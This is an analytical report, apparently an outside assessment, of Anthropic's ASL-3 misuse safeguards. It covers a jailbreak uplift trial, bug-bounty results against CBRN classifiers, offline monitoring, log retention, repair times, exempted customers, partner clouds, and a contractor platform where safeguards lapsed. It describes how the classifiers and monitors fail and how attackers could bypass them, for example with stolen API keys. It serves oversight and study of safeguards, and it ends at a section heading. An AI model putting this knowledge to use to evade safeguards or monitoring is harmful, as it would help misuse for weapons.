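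One exception in eight does not overturn the pattern, and the pass mark for question 2 can explain it. The mark was 4 points, close to the unrestricted average, so nobody could pass without giving a nearly complete answer. But the pass marks also weaken the other seven results. Anthropic acknowledged that participants moved on as soon as they passed, and their averages are at or just above the pass mark on most questions, such as 4.2 where the mark was 4 and 5.1 where it was 5. The scores therefore mostly reflect where people stopped, and are little guide to how good the answers could have become if someone had kept going, as a person who wanted the information would.

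Anthropic's other evidence is a small experiment, which comes closest to answering the key question of whether a novice with a working jailbreak can get further than a novice without one. It also resembles the controlled experiments Anthropic suggested in 2023.

The company recruited 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours, spread over two to three days, to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Anthropic split them into three groups of eight:

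- One group had only internet search tools.
- One group had a model without safeguards.
- One group had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert red-teamer.

People with extensive biosecurity experience graded the plans. The group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than the other two groups. The difference between the jailbreak group and the internet group was not statistically significant. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak removed much of the model's ability, and warned against assuming that all jailbreaks do the same.

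The conclusion about lost ability is reasonable. A difference has to be large to stand out in groups of eight, so the jailbreak group seems to have missed much of what the unrestricted model could provide.

In the caption to its chart, however, Anthropic wrote that people with the jailbreak "performed no better than" the internet group. The trial was far too small to establish that the jailbreak gave no advantage. A result that is not significant means only that chance could explain it, and with eight people per group, chance could explain even a large difference. If the two groups had had the same average score, the 95% margin of error would still have reached about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average) in each direction. At the upper end of that margin, the average person with the jailbreak would outscore about five in six of the people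 who had only the internet. A trial this small would fail to detect an advantage of that size more often than not.

To show that two groups are equal for practical purposes, researchers first choose the largest difference they would ignore, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Ruling out differences larger than half a standard deviation in either direction would take roughly 70 people per group. Anthropic did not say how large a difference it would ignore.

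The jailbreak group also had three days, while the others had two. The extra day should have helped, which makes the group's poor results stronger evidence for the safeguards. But the group needed that day because of technical problems with the model and the jailbreak tool. Anthropic confirmed that participants could get relevant answers through the tool, but a determined attacker would have much longer to get used to it.

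Later measurements suggest that the warning about other jailbreaks was right. Cunningham and colleagues tested Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% without a jailbreak to 32.3% under one attack, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but only to 49% under another. The researchers thought attackers could probably find new methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

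Larger experiments have not settled how much models help novices in practice. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory and that the results remained ambiguous. Part of the trouble was that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

### Later tests of Anthropic's classifiers

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues supplies many of the figures missing in May 2025. They compared four classifier systems using eight questions about CBRN weapons, and paid bounty hunters up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. In the table below, a universal jailbreak is an attack that did this for all eight.

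| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty hunters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads answers together with questions | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two stages: a cheap screen, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None |
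| Production version of January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

The last-generation system looks much like the one Anthropic tested before releasing Opus 4. It used small classifiers, and testers attacked it while it protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, as in the pre-launch bounty. Cunningham and colleagues do not say that the two systems are identical, and they trained their classifiers on CBRN weapons in general. Even so, their results are the best public indication of how the May 2025 classifiers would have fared against many human attackers.

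The deployed classifiers did worse than a reader might have expected from the public challenge. Bounty hunters found four universal jailbreaks, which they said took them 27 hours on average. Anthropic estimated the average in the challenge at 50 hours. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the questions and the way of counting hours differed. But Anthropic had warned of a change in this direction when it described the released classifiers as smaller and less prone to false alarms.

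The newer systems are better. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the production version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. That version refused only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, so Anthropic had improved robustness without returning to the heavy refusals of its first prototype. The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, but on a rough calculation there would still be about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none.

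The results also depend on who is attacking. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. An empty column in the table therefore means that a particular group, working for a particular reward, did not succeed. This applies to the production version too. Cunningham and colleagues thank UK AISI and US CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but do not report what these outsiders found.

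Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view about the limits of a bounty programme. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing a red-teaming method, probably with a lot of automation, that would surpass the combined efforts of its hundreds of bounty participants. It described this as a public goal, not a hard commitment.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards "and how they test them". Citing the essay, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. According to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026),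 the pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harm. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Lotz lists the pause among the safety steps Anthropic took voluntarily.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 and planned to improve its classifiers while customers were using the model. Eighteen months later, it instead held new models back from general release while it worked on its safety and security measures. Those models were far more capable than Opus 4, so the pause doesn't show whether the 2025 classifiers were adequate.

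## Detecting and repairing jailbreaks after release

Anthropic expected some people to get past its classifiers, so it planned to keep looking for new jailbreaks after releasing Opus 4 and to retrain the classifiers to block them. Two ASL-3 criteria, repair and monitoring, depend on this work.

Anthropic learns of a jailbreak from its own monitoring, a bug bounty participant or a firm that watches criminal forums. Staff then judge how serious it is, create similar training examples, retrain the classifier, and test and deploy the new version. Attackers can use the jailbreak until the new version is deployed, including during the time before Anthropic learns of it. Neither of the May 2025 reports estimates how long that time is.

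### How Anthropic looks for jailbreaks

A real-time classifier has to check every message while a customer waits, so it cannot be very large or slow. An offline monitor reviews conversations afterward, so it can use a more capable model. In its October 2024 plan, Anthropic gave the example of a cheap model, Claude 3 Haiku, scanning conversations and passing anything suspicious to the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

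In the activation report, Anthropic called offline monitoring "an important backstop". It planned to use the monitors to estimate how often people got past the classifiers, collect jailbreaks for retraining and measure false alarms. It acknowledged that the monitors cannot intervene immediately, so an attacker will already have the answer by the time one raises an alarm. It also said they work "subject to retention and privacy constraints", which means they cannot examine a conversation Anthropic has not kept.

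The delay does little damage if Anthropic is right that an attacker needs help for weeks, because Anthropic can close the account before the attacker asks the next question. Missing records are a bigger problem, because only someone who still has the earlier conversations can see a pattern that builds up over weeks.

An offline monitor can also miss a jailbreak because, like a real-time classifier, it fails to recognise a disguised question. Anthropic planned to check for this by running the monitors on traffic from its bug bounty programme, where it knows people are attempting jailbreaks, and measuring how many the monitors caught. It has not published the resulting detection rate.

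Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says that the company had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it had not found it "actionable enough to prioritize". In May 2025 Anthropic had cited offline monitoring as part of its case on both defence in depth and monitoring. It was also the only one of the three sources of warning based on what customers were doing with the model. The other two were a bounty programme, which relies on people reporting jailbreaks for payment, and a firm that watches forums for what people post or sell. Both are unlikely to detect someone who finds a jailbreak and keeps quiet about it. Some general misuse detection remained because the ASL-2 measures still applied, but Anthropic had presented offline monitoring as an addition to those.

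The bug bounty became the main source of new jailbreaks. At Opus 4's release, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, paying more for those that worked on more questions and gave better answers. It calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour. But someone with a one-in-ten chance of success could expect only about $52 an hour, which is much less attractive to an expert.

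By February 2026 Anthropic had raised the top reward to $45,000, and it said the programme had averaged more than 100 active hackers a month since May 2025. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and attack the classifiers through a special account, which lets Anthropic monitor and train on their attempts. Anthropic also pays smaller sums for jailbreaks that work on only some of the questions, which keeps participants interested and gives Anthropic earlier warning of a weakness.

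A later comparison suggests that the bounty hunters missed a good deal. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks. It compared the system with the best human entries on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks to months.

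This helps the defence, because Anthropic no longer has to wait for an outsider to report a weakness. But a month with few or no bounty reports is weaker evidence of safety than it seemed in 2025, because stronger attacks existed that more than a hundred paid hackers had not found. An attacker with similar tools might find them too, although a large automated search on a customer account would be easier to notice than a few careful questions.

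Anthropic also pays outside threat intelligence firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen credentials that give access to Claude. By February 2026 these firms had found no universal jailbreak of concern. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether none were circulating in private or the firms had not gained access to the places where they were.

The company's own investigators do find misuse by examining how people use its models. In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described cases from the previous nine months, all involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and said it had disrupted the activity in each one. It hopes to automate most of this work by January 2027. The first stage would cover cyberattacks on some of its products, but not biological weapons.

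### How long Anthropic keeps conversations

Investigators can search only stored conversations. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP required records to be kept for at least 30 days "to assist in the event of an emergency". Customers could hold the records themselves, for example in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic would consider exceptions for some low-risk uses. A similar rule covered use inside the company.

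The phrase that replaced it in October 2024, "any necessary retention of logs", appears under both the repair and the monitoring criteria. It sets no minimum retention period, and Anthropic decides what is necessary. Neither May 2025 report states how long the company would keep conversations with Opus 4.

How long Anthropic keeps records determines how far back it can look for people who used a jailbreak. Suppose that on 1 July 2025 a bounty hunter reports a jailbreak that has worked since the release on 22 May, 40 days earlier. With 30 days of records, Anthropic can look for anyone who used it in June and close their accounts, but it will miss anyone who used it only in May. With no records, it can still repair the classifier, but it cannot find out whether anyone has already used the jailbreak.

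The second situation was a real possibility because Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", under which it does not keep their conversations. Customers with confidential data have good reasons to want this. In a February 2026 goal, now listed in *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of targets Anthropic has met or dropped, the company wrote that offering zero retention to everyone would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse. It wanted clearer principles for deciding which customers should get the option, and promised an internal report on how changes to retention could improve its safeguards.

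Anthropic aimed to finish the report by 1 April 2026. It finished on 29 March and announced this on 2 April in a notice on its policy page, which included no change to retention periods. Anthropic had also promised to set a new goal within six weeks or say that it would not. On 5 May it chose not to set one. It said that it had begun a major project to improve retention for "certain future models", and that a public deadline would not help because other internal processes would keep the work moving.

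PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* dates the new retention policy to the June launch of two much more capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Stack, a technology news site, described it in August as a 30-day policy for "Mythos-class" models and expected it to remain in some form. On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise for businesses. According to The Stack, customers must still store data that Anthropic's automated systems can check for misuse, but they can keep it in their own cloud accounts and under their own retention policies. PYMNTS adds that the checks do not require anyone at Anthropic to read the data.

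The September arrangement is close to what Anthropic proposed in 2023, including the option for customers to hold the records. But the 2023 rule was meant for every ASL-3 model, and Anthropic replaced it before it had any such model. The September arrangement may also be looser than a fixed 30 days if customers can set the retention period themselves.

In February 2026, Anthropic lowered the priority of offline monitoring because it had not been useful enough. That same month, it wrote that keeping no data makes misuse harder to detect. The two statements may be connected, since monitoring with incomplete records produces fewer leads that anyone can follow up, but Anthropic did not say whether missing data was the reason. It has since returned to the method, at least in part, again listing offline monitoring among its layers of protection in a 2026 post about Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers.

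### How quickly Anthropic can repair a classifier

Anthropic's main repair technique is "jailbreak proliferation". A language model writes many variations on a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic trains the classifier to block them all. The aim is to teach the classifier the general method of attack, so that an attacker cannot get through again by changing a few words.

To test this, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming study by Sharma and colleagues and divided them by date. It generated variations on the earlier attacks, trained a classifier on those variations, and measured how many of the later attacks succeeded. The success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

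Splitting the prompts by date makes the test more realistic than a random split, because defenders also have to learn from past attacks and face future ones. But people who find a promising method tend to keep refining it, so many of the later attacks were probably variants of earlier ones. In the activation report, Anthropic acknowledged that the technique helps less against attacks unlike those in the training data.

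The people who wrote the later prompts were also not trying to beat the repaired classifier, which did not exist yet. After a real repair, an attacker would notice that the old method had stopped working and look for another. The experiment shows that Anthropic can block a known jailbreak and many similar ones, but not how long an attacker would take to find a new one. Even 40 successes could matter a great deal if several came from one method that worked on every question.

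Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but Anthropic said that deploying it could take days in some cases. It said it could often complete such a repair in 1 to 10 days, and that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness might require new defences that take weeks to months. Training accounts for so little of the slower repairs that speeding it up would hardly shorten them.

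Repairs can also hinder honest users by making the classifier block more harmless content. On the biology questions in GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, the share of harmless content blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% after a repair. Five repairs that each added as much would double the original rate. Anthropic thought it could prevent this increase by adding more examples of harmless advanced biology to the training data. That is plausible, but Anthropic reported no test of this.

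The February 2026 Risk Report provides the best evidence on actual repairs. Anthropic had fixed every jailbreak it knew of except the most recent, which it was still working on. It also admitted that jailbreaks found through the bounty programme and outside testers "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It did not say how long the repairs took or how long it had hoped they would take, so a reader cannot tell whether a typical repair took 11 days or three months. But the admission weakens Anthropic's May 2025 case, which relied on quick repairs to make up for the jailbreaks that its testing would miss.

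Anthropic found that many of the privately reported jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one might also stop others that nobody had reported.

### One day in five to ten

Anthropic combined its views on discovery and repair in the Deployment Safeguards Report, where it expected that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly known, and still working, on "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It counted a jailbreak as publicly known if anyone could readily find the method by searching the internet for a term such as "jailbreak". The estimate is central to Anthropic's case because Anthropic considered a publicly available jailbreak the most likely way for a novice to get sustained help.

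The report does not show how Anthropic arrived at the figure, but one can work out what the figure requires. The share of days on which a jailbreak is available depends on how often a new one appears publicly and how long each one lasts. If each lasts three days, a new one can appear at most once every 15 to 30 days. If each lasts ten days, the limit is one every 50 to 100 days. A deep flaw that takes 30 days to repair would use up the allowance for 150 to 300 days.

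An attacker with access one day in every five to ten would get 6 to 12 days of it during a 60-day project. How much protection this gives depends on how the attacker works.

Suppose the attacker has to alternate between asking the model questions and testing its answers in the laboratory. If the days with a working jailbreak fall at random, the attacker will wait four to nine days on average each time they need help. Ten consultations would add 40 to 90 days, so the project would take 100 to 150 days instead of 60. Each delay also gives Anthropic more time to notice and the attacker more chances to give up.

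If the attacker can collect most of the answers at the start, six days would be more than enough, and blocking the other 54 days would achieve very little. Anthropic's threat model involves "dozens of queries", which anyone can type in an afternoon. The participants in Anthropic's planning trial had an unrestricted model for only two days. A jailbreak would usually give worse answers than an unrestricted model, but the attacker would have it for three to six times as long.

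The estimate is therefore reassuring only to the extent that attackers need help throughout the project, which Anthropic thought likely but admitted was uncertain.

The estimate also leaves out jailbreaks that their finders keep private or sell. Anthropic thought these were less dangerous because other people would probably find the same method soon. A seller would have to avoid any customer who might report the method to Anthropic for the reward, and the purchase could expose the buyer to detection.

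Public jailbreaks were less of a problem than Anthropic had predicted. As of February 2026, it knew of no day since the release when a highly effective universal jailbreak had been publicly available. This is fairly good evidence that there was no such day, because Anthropic would probably have learned of a method that anyone could find with a simple search. But the estimate covers only public jailbreaks, and the slow repairs all involved jailbreaks that had never become public.

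### The 2023 promise on repair times

Anthropic had taken a different approach in version 1.0 of the RSP. It said it would promptly repair or mitigate any flaw it learned of that could enable catastrophic harm, for example within "50% of the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur". By that standard, if an attacker needed 60 days to cause the harm, Anthropic would have 30 days to act. The policy's summary table also listed "maximum jailbreak response times" among the ASL-3 measures.

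The 2023 figure of 30 days is a time limit for repairing one flaw, counted from the day Anthropic hears of it. The 2025 figure of six to twelve days is a forecast of how many days in total the public will have a working jailbreak, however many separate flaws are involved. The lower figure therefore doesn't by itself indicate a stricter standard.

Anthropic could meet either the 2023 example or the 2025 forecast while missing the other. A single public jailbreak repaired after 30 days would satisfy the 2023 example but would be available for half of a 60-day project, far above the 2025 forecast. If Anthropic repaired every jailbreak in three days, ten times faster than the 2023 example required, but a new one appeared each time it fixed the last, attackers would still have access on all 60 days.

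The 2023 wording had the clear advantage of also covering private reports. A bounty hunter's discovery started the repair period even if nobody else knew about it. If Anthropic had turned the example into a firm limit, the delays it mentioned in February 2026 could have been measured against it. The current criterion requires only that repairs be prompt enough to stop the system from "meaningfully increasing" an attacker's ability to do harm, which outsiders cannot check from dates alone.

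Neither version does much to stop an attacker who gets everything useful from the model in the first two days. The 2023 time limit depends on how long the whole attack takes, including the laboratory work, so Anthropic has more time to repair the flaw when the attack is long, even if the attacker has already finished using the model.

### What would have counted as failure

The monitoring criterion requires Anthropic to "prespecify" what evidence would show that the risk from the running system is still acceptable, and calls for regular reviews. Stating beforehand which results would be acceptable will make it harder for Anthropic to explain away bad ones later.

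The Deployment Safeguards Report does describe a process. Anthropic said it would reassess its whole argument at least once a year and review it before releasing a substantially different model. It also listed seven things to watch:

- changes in its understanding of the threat
- whether it could still provide each of its main safeguards
- differences in protection between products
- public jailbreaks
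- leaked credentials and other failures of access control
- gaps in what the classifiers cover
- whether the bounty still attracted enough people and paid enough

If Anthropic learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

Anthropic committed to the deadline but gave almost no numbers for the events that would start it. It wrote that it might strengthen its defences if there were "excessive public exploits" or if jailbreaking took "minimal effort", without quantifying either. It listed possible responses as examples and did not commit to any of them. The availability estimate comes closest to a measurable test, but Anthropic said only that if jailbreaks were available "far more frequently" than expected, it would very likely be able to notice and "consider costly remediations".

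| Measure | Figure given in May 2025 | Result reported in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public, highly effective universal jailbreaks | Available on at most 1 day in 5–10 | None known |
| Repair time | Often 1–10 days, longer for deep flaws | Longer than hoped for privately found jailbreaks, with no figure |
| Active bounty hunters | None | More than 100 a month on average |
| Share of jailbreaks that offline monitors catch | None | None, and monitoring de-emphasised |

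Anthropic could reply that the criterion asks for evidence, which need not be numerical. But it can count the days a jailbreak stays open, the hours a tester needs to find one and the share of known attacks its monitors catch, even though it cannot count catastrophes that have not happened. For instance, it could have committed to investigating if there was a public jailbreak on more than 12 days in any 60-day period.

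The unpublished version of the report may contain such limits. But Anthropic said which criteria it was withholding details on, and monitoring was not among them. For monitoring, it referred to the published section. On this evidence, Anthropic met the criterion's requirement to define a review process but only weakly met its requirement to specify evidence in advance.

The lack of limits mattered within a year. Anthropic had said it would check that it could still provide certain safeguards, including offline monitoring, but by February 2026 it had made offline monitoring a lower priority. It was also repairing jailbreaks more slowly than it wanted. Either problem may have required an investigation and corrective action within 30 days, but Anthropic did not say whether it had treated them that way. It said it was working on repair times and would discuss them again in its next Risk Report.

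In a footnote to the availability estimate, Anthropic had said that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions as a result, it would treat that period as somewhat worse than one with a universal jailbreak. It expected such periods to be rare, and it repeated this in February 2026. By then, the lapse on the contractor platforms that The Next Web later reported had already lasted about nine months. Anthropic also described regular tests in February that compared blocking on its own service and on the Amazon and Google clouds, but it did not list the contractor platforms.

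Anthropic could search the contractors' conversations for misuse afterwards only because it had kept them. It disclosed the outage in the chemical and biological weapons section of its August 2026 Risk Report. According to thezvi, it also used that section to revise its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

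## Exempted customers and partner cloud platforms

Anthropic lets some customers use Claude without its classifiers because they work on subjects the classifiers block. Other customers use Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, which runs part of the system. Two of the seven criteria in the ASL-3 Deployment Standard cover these cases, and Anthropic published less evidence on them than on almost anything else.

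### Why Anthropic exempts some customers

A classifier cannot distinguish a vaccine developer from an attacker based on a question about growing a virus. Without exemptions, Anthropic would have to turn the developer away or loosen the classifier for everyone.

There is also a safety argument for exemptions. The CBRN-3 threshold is about people with basic technical training, and a working virologist already knows much of what a novice could learn from Claude. But the virologist has a laboratory and practical skill, so a little help might be more useful to them than to a novice. Anyone who gets into the virologist's account also has the same exempted access.

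### How Anthropic said it vets them

In the activation report, Anthropic said it grants "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions" to organisations it already has a relationship with. Before doing so, it checks that the organisation is legitimate, has "basic security measures" and has followed Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor exempted customers and may switch the classifiers back on if it finds misuse or use beyond what it agreed to.

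In the companion report, Anthropic added that staff vet customers by hand and that the customer must have a legitimate business need. It also described the exemption more broadly, as access to models "whose output isn't restricted" by the real-time classifiers. Readers cannot tell whether exemptions were usually targeted or unrestricted. A customer with a targeted exemption might be free to ask about one family of viruses but still be blocked on everything else, while a customer with unrestricted output has no filter.

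Anthropic also did not say how many customers it had exempted, how many it had refused, what requirements applicants had to meet, or whether anyone had audited the results.

Its earlier texts set different conditions:

| Text | Who could get weaker safeguards | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0, September 2023 | A select group of vetted users whose beneficial work cannot be separated from dangerous capabilities | Safe access with "sufficient oversight" |
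| October 2024 plan | Partners that pass "enhanced due diligence" | Trustworthiness and a beneficial use |
| RSP 2.0, October 2024 (kept in 2.2) | "Trusted users" | Criteria for access, and proof that other controls give "equivalent levels of assurance" |
| Activation report, May 2025 | Organisations Anthropic already deals with | Legitimacy, basic security and a record of compliance |

The 2023 version set a stricter security standard than the "basic" one Anthropic described by 2025. Its hypothetical example was giving a small group of cancer researchers access to potentially harmful biology capabilities, at organisations committed to "strong, well defined, and thoroughly vetted" security and internal controls.

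The 2025 reports also put less emphasis on the purpose of a customer's project. In the October 2024 plan, Anthropic made the project's benefit one of two key tests and called the vetting a "compensating control" for the missing safeguards. The 2025 reports mention only a business need, but a legitimate, secure and compliant company could still want the model for reckless research. In November 2025, Anthropic added criteria for judging whether an organisation's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially increase the risk of harm. These criteria seem to fill the gap, although staff may already have been considering this risk informally.

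### A process without proof of equivalence

Unlike the other texts, RSP 2.0 requires Anthropic to demonstrate something. According to its changelog, Anthropic kept intensive red-teaming as a requirement for systems open to the general public, but replaced it with a combination of access controls and monitoring for trusted users. The demonstration matters because tests of the classifiers provide no assurance about an exempted customer, so all of it has to come from the access controls and monitoring.

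Anthropic claimed in the activation report that its approach met the goal of establishing criteria for differentiated access, which is the first half of the criterion, but it did not mention the second half, on equivalent assurance. In the companion report, Anthropic matched each criterion to its evidence, and for trusted users it cited a two-sentence section on access controls. So there is evidence that a vetting process existed, but almost none that it protects as well as the classifiers do.

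Anthropic could have produced some evidence about its monitoring of exempted accounts without helping an attacker. For example, its staff could have used an exempted account to ask the questions a weapon-builder would ask, and timed how long the monitors took to notice. It published block rates and hours of effort for the classifiers, but no comparable figure for exempted accounts.

### A stolen key or a wrongly approved customer

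Anthropic's companion report lists abuse of an exemption as the fourth of its seven "threat variants". An attacker could either win approval as a trusted customer or exploit a customer who already has it, for instance by stealing an API key. Customers' software sends this string of characters with each request to identify the account, so anyone who copies it can pose as the customer.

Someone who stole an API key from a fully exempted customer would face no classifiers. Their only obstacle would be Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, which many public jailbreaks defeat. In that case, the ASL-3 protections against misuse would be little stronger than the ASL-2 ones.

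Anthropic judged this "overall unlikely" because it monitors how trusted customers use the model, watches for leaked keys, and sets security requirements for those customers.

Anthropic pays threat intelligence firms to watch for leaks, and in particular to look for markets in keys from exempted organisations. This works best against thieves who sell the keys, because a thief who keeps a key for personal use never appears on such a market.

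Monitoring should work better in principle, but exempted customers are hard to monitor because their ordinary questions would set off an alarm if other customers asked them. A thief using a virology company's account to ask about virology wouldn't stand out by subject. The thief might stand out by location, hours or volume, but Anthropic did not say whether it checks these. Anthropic later gave offline monitoring a lower priority, without saying whether that included the monitoring of exempted customers.

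The vetting protects better against front companies. Anthropic wants an existing relationship and a history of compliance, so an attacker would have to run a plausible organisation and behave well for some time. That would be hard for the lone novice in Anthropic's threat model.

An employee of a properly approved organisation has a much easier route. Until 19 November 2025, Anthropic granted exemptions to large organisations as a whole. It then limited exemptions to individual employees who demonstrably needed the access, while still reviewing the organisation's security. This was a clear improvement, but for the first six months a large customer's exemption could cover staff who had no need for it.

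Something close to the stolen-key scenario has since happened, though the key did not come from an exempted customer. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks. Detection was slow, and Anthropic has never quantified that part of its trusted-user argument.

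### How many people have exemptions

Anthropic published the first figures on exemptions in its February 2026 Risk Report. One major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them, not counting users of Claude Gov, a government product.

The maximum of 10,000 people is much larger than the small group of researchers that Anthropic described in 2023. The actual number may be lower, and a single large company with its own security department may be easier to supervise than the same number of scattered customers. But the number of people still matters when a single case of misuse could do serious harm. If each exempted person had a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing the access in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be 1 in 2,000 with 50 people and nearly 1 in 10 with 10,000.

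Claude Gov could reach far more people. It runs on Amazon's cloud for Secret and Top Secret work, where Anthropic said it was willing to serve any number of authorised users, within its capacity, without requiring classifiers. Anthropic noted that millions of people hold the necessary US clearances, but did not say how many use Claude Gov.

Anthropic says in its defence that the government vets these people thoroughly and repeatedly, and that they can use the product only on isolated networks from secured locations. These are stronger checks than most companies could make. But the government grants a clearance when it judges that someone can be trusted with secrets, whether or not they need help with virology. The 2023 text required each user to have a beneficial purpose that could not be separated from the dangerous capability. An official who drafts budget memos on a classified network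 has no such purpose. Anthropic also described no monitoring of its own on those networks, although it redacted part of its account of access controls.

More recently, Anthropic has moved towards partial exemptions. In August 2026 it promised "trusted access pathways" for biologists whose work Fable 5 still blocks. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic presents as a separate route, gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. If those safeguards still block the most dangerous requests, a stolen account would be much less useful to an attacker than one with a full exemption.

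### Claude on other companies' clouds

Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud provider they already use. The last criterion of the Deployment Standard requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet all the other criteria on those platforms, even if the provider has different safeguards.

According to a table in Anthropic's activation report, the company's real-time classifiers were consistent across environments, its access controls were uniform, and its bug bounty and threat intelligence did not depend on the platform. Offline monitoring and jailbreak repair operated everywhere, but "with some technical implementation differences". Anthropic did not explain these differences, and it kept the supporting documents confidential in the companion report.

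Some differences, such as a different format for storing logs, would be harmless, but others would not. If conversations stay in the partner's or the customer's systems, Anthropic may be able to monitor less of them. Fixes may also take longer to deploy if a retrained classifier has to go through a partner's own release process.

Slow fixes on one platform can undo much of the benefit of fast fixes on others, because attackers can choose where to buy access. Suppose a new public jailbreak appears every 30 days, and Anthropic fixes it in three days on its own service but nine on a partner's. A public jailbreak would then work on one day in ten on Anthropic's service and three days in ten on the partner's. Anthropic forecast one day in five to ten, or less, and gave no separate figure for partner platforms.

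Confidentiality is a fair reason to withhold contracts and system designs, but a weaker one for withholding the average repair time on each cloud.

Anthropic had relied more on contracts in 2023. In RSP 1.0, it promised to check its distribution contracts against the policy and required each one to have a mechanism to bind the partner to "the same or similar safety measures". It also extended automated misuse detection to partners' internal use of its models. In RSP 2.0, it asked for documentation instead and assigned the review of major deployment contracts to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

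The newer rule is broader because it covers every criterion, from red-teaming to monitoring. But unlike a contract, a document describing what happens on a partner's platform gives Anthropic no remedy if the partner stops doing it. Anthropic may well have kept such clauses in its contracts. The activation report lists security controls that partners "must implement", but Anthropic published no such list for misuse.

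In October 2024 Anthropic named consistency between platforms as a subject of continuing research, and in May 2025 it promised regular tests of whether its safeguards performed equally well on different products. The cross-cloud tests it described in February 2026 cover only classifier blocking, which it had already called consistent. It has not published a comparison of monitoring or repair times. Claude Gov is an exception to the claim that the classifiers were the same everywhere, because it runs on a partner's cloud and does not require them.

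### The platforms Anthropic left out

The largest known failure to apply safeguards consistently was the eleven-month lapse on the contractor feedback platforms, which Anthropic had not counted as a source of risk. About five times as many people had access to those platforms as the life sciences company's exemptions allowed, and they were in effect exempt without anyone having decided to exempt them.

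The Next Web traced the failure to a software setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never received the exchanges that the classifiers would have flagged. RSP 1.0 had directly addressed this kind of use. It called for automated detection in internal research and training, with logs that staff monitored for harmful use. RSP 2.2, in force for the first nine months of the gap, allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users only if other controls compensated. The outside vendors' vetting was often poor and reviewers received no flagged exchanges, so it is hard to see what could have provided equivalent assurance.

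Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. It had Claude Sonnet 5 search about 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, and the most concerning were a handful that could have served either good or harmful purposes.

Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have gotten a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. The attacker's questions would then have been among the transcripts that staff checked least. If ten of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few people a few days.

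## Limits on outgoing data were preliminary

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it used more than 100 security controls to protect Claude's weights from theft. Many were familiar from other security-conscious companies. A more unusual one, called an egress bandwidth control, limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Of the main new controls Anthropic described, this was the only one it called preliminary.

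### How a limit protects the weights

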